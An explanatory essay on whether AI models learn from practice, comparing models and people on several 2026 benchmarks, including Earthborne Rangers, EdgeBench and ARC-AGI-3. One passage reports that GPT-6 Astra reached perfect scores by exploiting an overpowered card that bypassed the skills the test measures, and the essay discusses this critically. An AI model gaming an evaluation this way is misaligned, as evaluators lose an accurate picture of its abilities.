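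The third step is the weakest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Patel's essay that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but he regards both as differences of degree. He also guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet made this easy for ordinary users. Cursor, as described earlier, already trains its model on users' reactions every five hours, without special exercises for each task. But it trains one model on everyone's reactions, rather than giving each customer a model that has learned their taste.

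Patel returned to the subject in a December 2025 essay, excerpted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were spending heavily on training models in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close. But training in advance could make later learning fast, as schooling does for people. It can also be worthwhile because every copy of a model gets a skill that each human worker has to learn separately. Patel expects models to improve gradually at learning on the job, and to reach the human level in perhaps another 5 to 10 years.

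### A little-known board game

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes the group's test of the second step. A model plays ten times through the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so the model is unlikely to have memorised good strategies. The game also consists almost entirely of cards, so difficulty interpreting images is not much of a handicap. Each playthrough offers 21 objectives, which the model has to discover for itself. A playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

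The model's score is the better of its last two playthroughs. The model is told this, so it can use the first eight to experiment. It has the rulebook and a folder for notes. The notes matter because the record of play soon becomes too long for the context window, and the software then replaces it with a summary in a step called compaction.

In July 2026, Ou and Burnham reported in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over up to 30 playthroughs. The scores were far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had reached. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

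The models' play suggested why. In this game, damage ("fatigue") uses up the player's cards, and a day ends when the cards run out, so a player who takes less fatigue gets more turns.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | About 15 |

The models often pursued objectives before dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were tiring them out. They also experimented little with their decks of cards, which players build before the game starts. The main choices allow 32 basic types of deck, and players may complete twice as many objectives with the best type as with the worst. Every model used a single type for at least half its practice games, and some never tried another.

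Ou and Burnham then gave the models a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. With it, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Failing to work out a good strategy therefore explained only part of the gap, since the models also struggled to carry out one that somebody else had written. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

### People at the same table

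Between 15 July and 15 August, Epoch AI gave people the same test. It recruited 15 participants from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and two dropped out. The other 13 played through a text interface with nearly the same information as the models. They earned $30 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. They had up to ten playthroughs but could stop early if they announced beforehand which two would count. The highest score by any person so far is 21 out of 21.

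There were only thirteen players, and their experience with games, including this one, varied. Their average is therefore a rough guide to how this group played, not an estimate of how well a typical beginner would learn.

The models' results changed abruptly in September. According to Epoch AI's author page *Benjamin Ou*, GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The card let the model skip most of the fatigue and travel planning that the test was supposed to measure. Earlier models had used the card without using its full power. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September.

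The ban is reasonable, but it complicates the comparison with people, because the human scores come from July and August, when the card was available, while the newer models have to play without it. The best human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI considers the approach legitimate. Epoch AI found that the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other models, but this doesn't show whether it would have changed the human scores.

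Epoch AI says that since GPT-6 Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best. A model could get these scores by playing well from the start without learning anything, so the test needs a separate measure of learning.

### Two ways to compute a learning score

For a model, Epoch AI compares two separate runs. One copy gets ten playthroughs, eight of them for practice. A fresh copy gets only two and is told to score as highly as it can from the first playthrough. The learning score is the first copy's best result in its last two playthroughs minus the second copy's best result.

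Because nobody can make a fresh copy of a person, Epoch AI calculates a person's learning score by subtracting their best result in the first two playthroughs from their best in the two that count. Suppose a woman treats her first two games as exploration and scores 6 at best, then reaches 11 in the games that count. Her learning score is 5. If she had tried for points from the start, she might have scored 8 in the early games, and the same final skill would have given her a learning score of 3. A model with exactly her abilities would get a learning score of 3.

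The human figures may therefore be too high. Epoch AI thinks the effect is limited, because the game is hard for beginners anyway and the records of play show people trying in earnest from the start. But the two numbers still measure slightly different things, and a gap of one or two objectives between a person and a model could come from the method alone.

At the end of July 2026, models showed no learning by this measure, with scores that were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained between 2 and 3.

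Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, reviewed an early version of the test at Epoch AI's request. It praised the game as a test of play but concluded that it "may measure continual learning" while making learning harder than necessary. The models filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them, so the auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. They also wanted a warning before each compaction, the same compaction method for all models, and many more playthroughs.

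Epoch AI tried 18 playthroughs and found that the extra ones had little effect. It chose not to make models reorganise their notes or to warn them before each compaction, because it wants to measure how well they manage their notes and compaction by themselves. It also let each model use its own company's compaction method, since customers would probably use that method. These choices are defensible, and people also have to decide what to write down. But a low learning score could reflect bad note-taking rather than an inability to benefit from good notes.

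Technical settings affect scores about as much as practice does. When Epoch AI changed the length at which compaction happens, GPT-5.5's score moved by 13.3 percentage points, or about 2.8 of the 21 objectives. Claude Fable 5's score moved by 11.9 points in the opposite direction. These shifts are as large as most of the learning scores reported in October. The auditors also found a bug in the game software, which Epoch AI fixed on 27 August, after the human players had finished.

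A later paper, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5's gain of 5 objectives seems to give it a claim to being first, but the gain came from only one setting, which may be why Ou does not count it. If the title's comparison with people uses the two learning scores described above, it probably understates the models' learning slightly, because the human score is more likely to be inflated.

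### Experience compared with a fresh start

Earthborne Rangers is only one game. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests models on six kinds of work, including exploring a database, forecasting disease outbreaks and playing poker. Each is a series of problems that share something the model can discover only by working through them. In the database task, for example, the tables have meaningless names, and some store prices in cents while others use dollars. The model answers 40 questions and scores higher if it needs fewer searches.

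A rising score could simply mean that the later questions were easier. Asawa and colleagues therefore give the same model each problem twice, once with its experience of the earlier problems and once without. The difference is the gain. They then divide it by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A model that averages 40 points without experience and 55 with it, out of a possible 100, has a normalised gain of 15 ÷ 60 = 25%. The best result in the study was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

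That model had no special memory system and kept the whole history of its work in its context. When it had to rely on a notepad, its gain fell to 18.2%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 20.1% to 7.8%. A more elaborate system, which kept a "playbook" of lessons, cost twice as much as the winner and gained 8.6%. The notes evidently lost information that the models could have used.

Models also kept early errors about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Halfway through, the task renames tables and changes formats, so some of what they had learned correctly becomes wrong too. The doctors who still believed in discredited treatments had a similar problem, though over decades instead of 40 questions. No system learned much on a task that involved drawing conclusions from medical studies, apparently because of misleading chance correlations.

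The 25.4% figure measures the model against a maximum score, not against people, who might also fall well short of that maximum. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier and predate the ones that later improved at Earthborne Rangers.

A test of agents on much longer tasks found steadier improvement. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models at least 12 hours for each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and games. The models could test their work themselves or submit it to a hidden judge, then revise it. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely followed a curve called a log-sigmoid:

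S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of it, and β sets how sharply the score rises. With an invented ceiling of 60, a halfway time of one hour and β = 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 55 after twelve. Like the learning curves for retrained models, this one flattens towards a limit. Single tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps that disappeared in the average. The same happens when psychologists average people's practice curves. In one task, reconstructing a published gravitational-wave signal, only 27 of the model's 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score.

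The best score so far can never fall, so it would rise over repeated attempts even if the model were guessing. The researchers tested whether experience added anything beyond this effect by running Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, reached 36.1. Accumulated experience therefore added 6.9 points beyond repeated attempts.

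*EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed doubles about every three months. Learning speed here means the number of points a model gained in the two hours after its first attempt, on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about equally. This gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Choosing tasks with equal first scores only partly separates learning from knowledge, because a newer model may already know more about how to improve a first draft, and its first score would not reflect this.

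### Fewer moves than people

ARC-AGI-3 offers a closer comparison with people. It is a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize organisation tested about 500 members of the public, who between them could solve every game. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who finished.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than models even after models could finish the games. The baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, but this should make it harder to beat, so it doesn't explain the result. However, ARC Prize paid people for their time and for each game completed, so they had no financial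 reason to save moves and might have used fewer with such an incentive.

Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. In a second set-up, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, it also keeps its hidden reasoning.

| Effort setting | Standard set-up | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
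| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The standard set-up treats all companies' models alike, so it is better for comparing them with one another. The second set-up is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because people don't forget their train of thought between moves. A third set-up, in which Astra could write programs to search for solutions, is further from the human test, because the people had no scratch pad and couldn't run code.

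Learning in one game may not carry over to another. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes a study in which models rewrote the software through which other models played ARC-AGI-3. Scores rose on the games used for development. They also rose by an average of 2.8 points on unfamiliar games, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 7.4.

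Another study compared people and models by their choices instead of their scores. According to *Guo ら*, a Japanese summary by Fukai (2026), Guo and colleagues had 32 students play a total of 709 matches of three competitive games. Most students gradually stopped taking the largest immediate gain and began to plan ahead, and 29 of the 32 improved on the measure chosen for their game. Four AI agents designed to learn from their own experience improved only briefly and irregularly. The researchers concluded that the agents reflected on their games but failed to turn those reflections into lasting changes in play.

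### Learning with fixed weights

None of these experiments retrained a model, so the weights stayed the same and whatever the models learned was in their context, notes or files. Asawa and colleagues say that they did not test methods that update weights. A model's score on Earthborne Rangers, whether flat or rising, therefore does not show whether retraining would work.

The results bear indirectly on retraining. If a model can find its own mistakes and write down what to do differently, a developer could train it on those notes, though contradictory notes would make contradictory training data. If the notes become good enough, some corrections may not need retraining, just as the heating forecasters stayed current with fresh measurements instead of new weights.

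A direct test would need three copies of a model. After the practice games, one would keep its notes, one would train on them and then lose them, and one would start fresh. If the trained copy matched the copy with notes, the learning would have moved into the weights. The researchers would then need to train it on something else and test it again, since later training can erase a correction stored in weights. The self-distillation experiments described earlier did part of this with facts and tool use, but a long game would be a harder test because much of the skill lies in decisions that nobody has written down.

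A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) gives agents a growing set of tools, written skills and specialist helpers, and retests the agents on old tasks as the set grows. Some leading agents failed tasks they had previously solved, and in the worst case the benchmark's measure of retained performance fell by 34.7%. This resembles the forgetting that retraining causes, but removing the additions would presumably undo it, because the model has not changed.

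Some experimental designs remove the sharp division between context and weights. "Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?" describes Titans, a design from Google researchers with a memory module that adjusts its own weights as it processes text, making the largest changes when the text is surprising. In a related experiment, the same researchers had models learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, in sequence. An ordinary model relying on its context forgot much of the first language when it learned the second. A version with three levels of memory, updated at different speeds, did nearly as well as when it learned only one language.

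The largest of these models had only 8 billion weights. The approach would also make a service more expensive to run. Companies save money by processing many customers' requests together with one shared set of weights, and they would lose some of that saving if each customer's copy learned different things.

### What has to match

The same test can be a different task for a person and a model, mainly because they knew different things beforehand. Someone who takes in 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is tens of thousands of times as much text. The person has also spent those years seeing, moving and dealing with other people, so the ratio is not a fair measure of total experience. Still, ten playthroughs add very little to what either already knew, and a fast learner may simply have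 started closer to the answer.

Using an obscure game reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A person or model that has never seen Earthborne Rangers can still benefit from having read about hundreds of other card games. Ou and Burnham suggest that training on similar games could raise the models' scores, and that AI companies have probably not made it a priority. If a company did this, a later model might seem to learn much faster when it had already been taught the general skill. Prior experience can also make people seem to learn faster, so researchers who test novices usually ask about it.

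The amount of practice also depends on what the researchers count. Astra needed about half as many moves as people in ARC-AGI-3, but it cost much more to run. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game, while Astra's run through the games at maximum effort cost more than $17,000. The number of attempts matters to a surgeon who can practise on only a few patients, while a company that can run a simulation a million times cares more about the cost of each run.

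Patel compares an employee over six months with one released model over the same period. But developers retrain models and release new versions, so it is also reasonable to compare the employee with the series of models. Ou and Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, found that leading models went within months from barely winning that card game to winning over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. This progress came entirely from new releases, each of which started from a higher level than the one before, as happened with the early results on Earthborne Rangers.

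Medicine improves partly because newly trained doctors replace older ones who have not kept up, much as new model releases replace old ones. This is little help to someone who relies on a particular doctor or model. But a series of releases is more relevant than a single model to whether retraining corrects errors, because retraining is part of what produces the series. New releases often also have different designs and more computing power, so their progress reflects the combined effect of all these changes, including the additional training.

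### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies an old distinction from the study of language and the mind. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. A person with a mouthful of food speaks badly but still knows the language. Firestone argues that researchers often allow for this gap between competence and performance in people and animals but not in machines.

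Firestone's main examples come from image recognition. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a program misname it. Such mistakes don't prove that the program sees differently from people. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so they may resist the trick partly because they can't see the change. The program also has to choose from a fixed list of names. When Zhou and Firestone showed people strange patterns that a program had labelled as ordinary objects and asked them to guess the label, their accuracy was well above chance. Firestone recommends giving people and programs the same limits where possible, and otherwise adapting the task so that their different limits don't hide what either can do.

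At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 98.0% in the other with the same weights, so the lower score was not the limit of what the model could do. It is less clear whether the early results on Earthborne Rangers also understate what the models could do. Ou and Burnham tried other software and let the models run code, but neither helped significantly, so they are less likely to have missed an easy way to improve the models' play.

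The distinction applies to success too. Astra's perfect scores came from one card, so they showed little about its ability to manage fatigue or plan a route. A good result is evidence of competence only if the player would also do well without that shortcut. Epoch AI's ban was meant to test this.

Before retraining a model, a developer should find out why it failed. If the model lost its reasoning between steps, better software can fix the error at once, while training might teach the model a clumsy way to work without that reasoning. If the model fails in every reasonable set-up, even with good instructions, changing its weights is a more sensible next step.

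### What a matched comparison can establish

When people and models have the same information, number of attempts and scoring, a comparison can show how fast each improves under those conditions. It can also show where they make different kinds of mistakes. The fatigue figures showed a weakness in the models' play that the total score would have hidden, and the ring attacks on Go programs exposed a fault that amateur players do not share. Developers can use findings like these to decide what to work on next.

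Similar learning curves don't show that people and models learn in the same way. *EdgeBench* derives its log-sigmoid curve from a theory in which each solved part of a task helps to unlock others. But three other S-shaped curves fitted the data almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. Many different processes start slowly, speed up and level off, so a good fit isn't enough to identify which one produced the curve.

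A failure by particular models in particular conditions also does not show that no model could succeed. In July 2026 the best models showed no sign of learning Earthborne Rangers with practice, but before the end of the year some were improving almost as much as people. ARC Prize's expectation about moves also turned out to be wrong.

Success in a game is equally weak evidence of the ability to do a job. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which is among the models that learned Earthborne Rangers best. This supports Patel's view that models still lack something, but a test of finished work doesn't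 show whether that is learning, judgement or knowledge of what the employer wants.

### Learning that builds on itself

Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, suggests that the main thing large models lack is cumulative learning. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may also deepen her understanding of the old ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they do not learn an entirely new field as efficiently as one would expect from that much training.

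A test of this would measure how the speed of learning changes from one subject to the next. Suppose a person needs 100 examples to learn a first unfamiliar subject and 40 to learn a tenth, while a model needs 50 for every subject. A test on the first subject alone would rank the model higher and would not show that the person learns faster by the tenth.

The benchmarks described above mostly repeat one task, so they can't show whether Lampinen is right. *Continual Learning Bench* comes closest, because it measures how well a model does on the first problem after conditions change, before it has had any feedback on the new conditions. Some systems, including GPT-5.4 with its full history in context, carried over almost nothing to these first problems. Most of their gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

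Lampinen sees two possible remedies. One is for models to write notes, look them up when needed and gradually train on them. This combines existing methods and is held back partly by cost. The other is to change the division between learning in context and learning in weights, which may itself be the obstacle. Brains also have several learning systems, but these overlap, and connections between nerve cells change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime. A language model has one learning process that lasts as long as a conversation and another that usually stops before release, with little in between.

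Lampinen adds that a model may not need human-like learning to achieve a particular goal. It might discover something in a new field before a mathematician does, even if the mathematician learns the field more efficiently. That can be acceptable to an employer who only wants a proof, but one who wants this month's corrections to make next month's work easier needs either the kind of learning he thinks is missing or a developer willing to keep retraining the model to make up for it.
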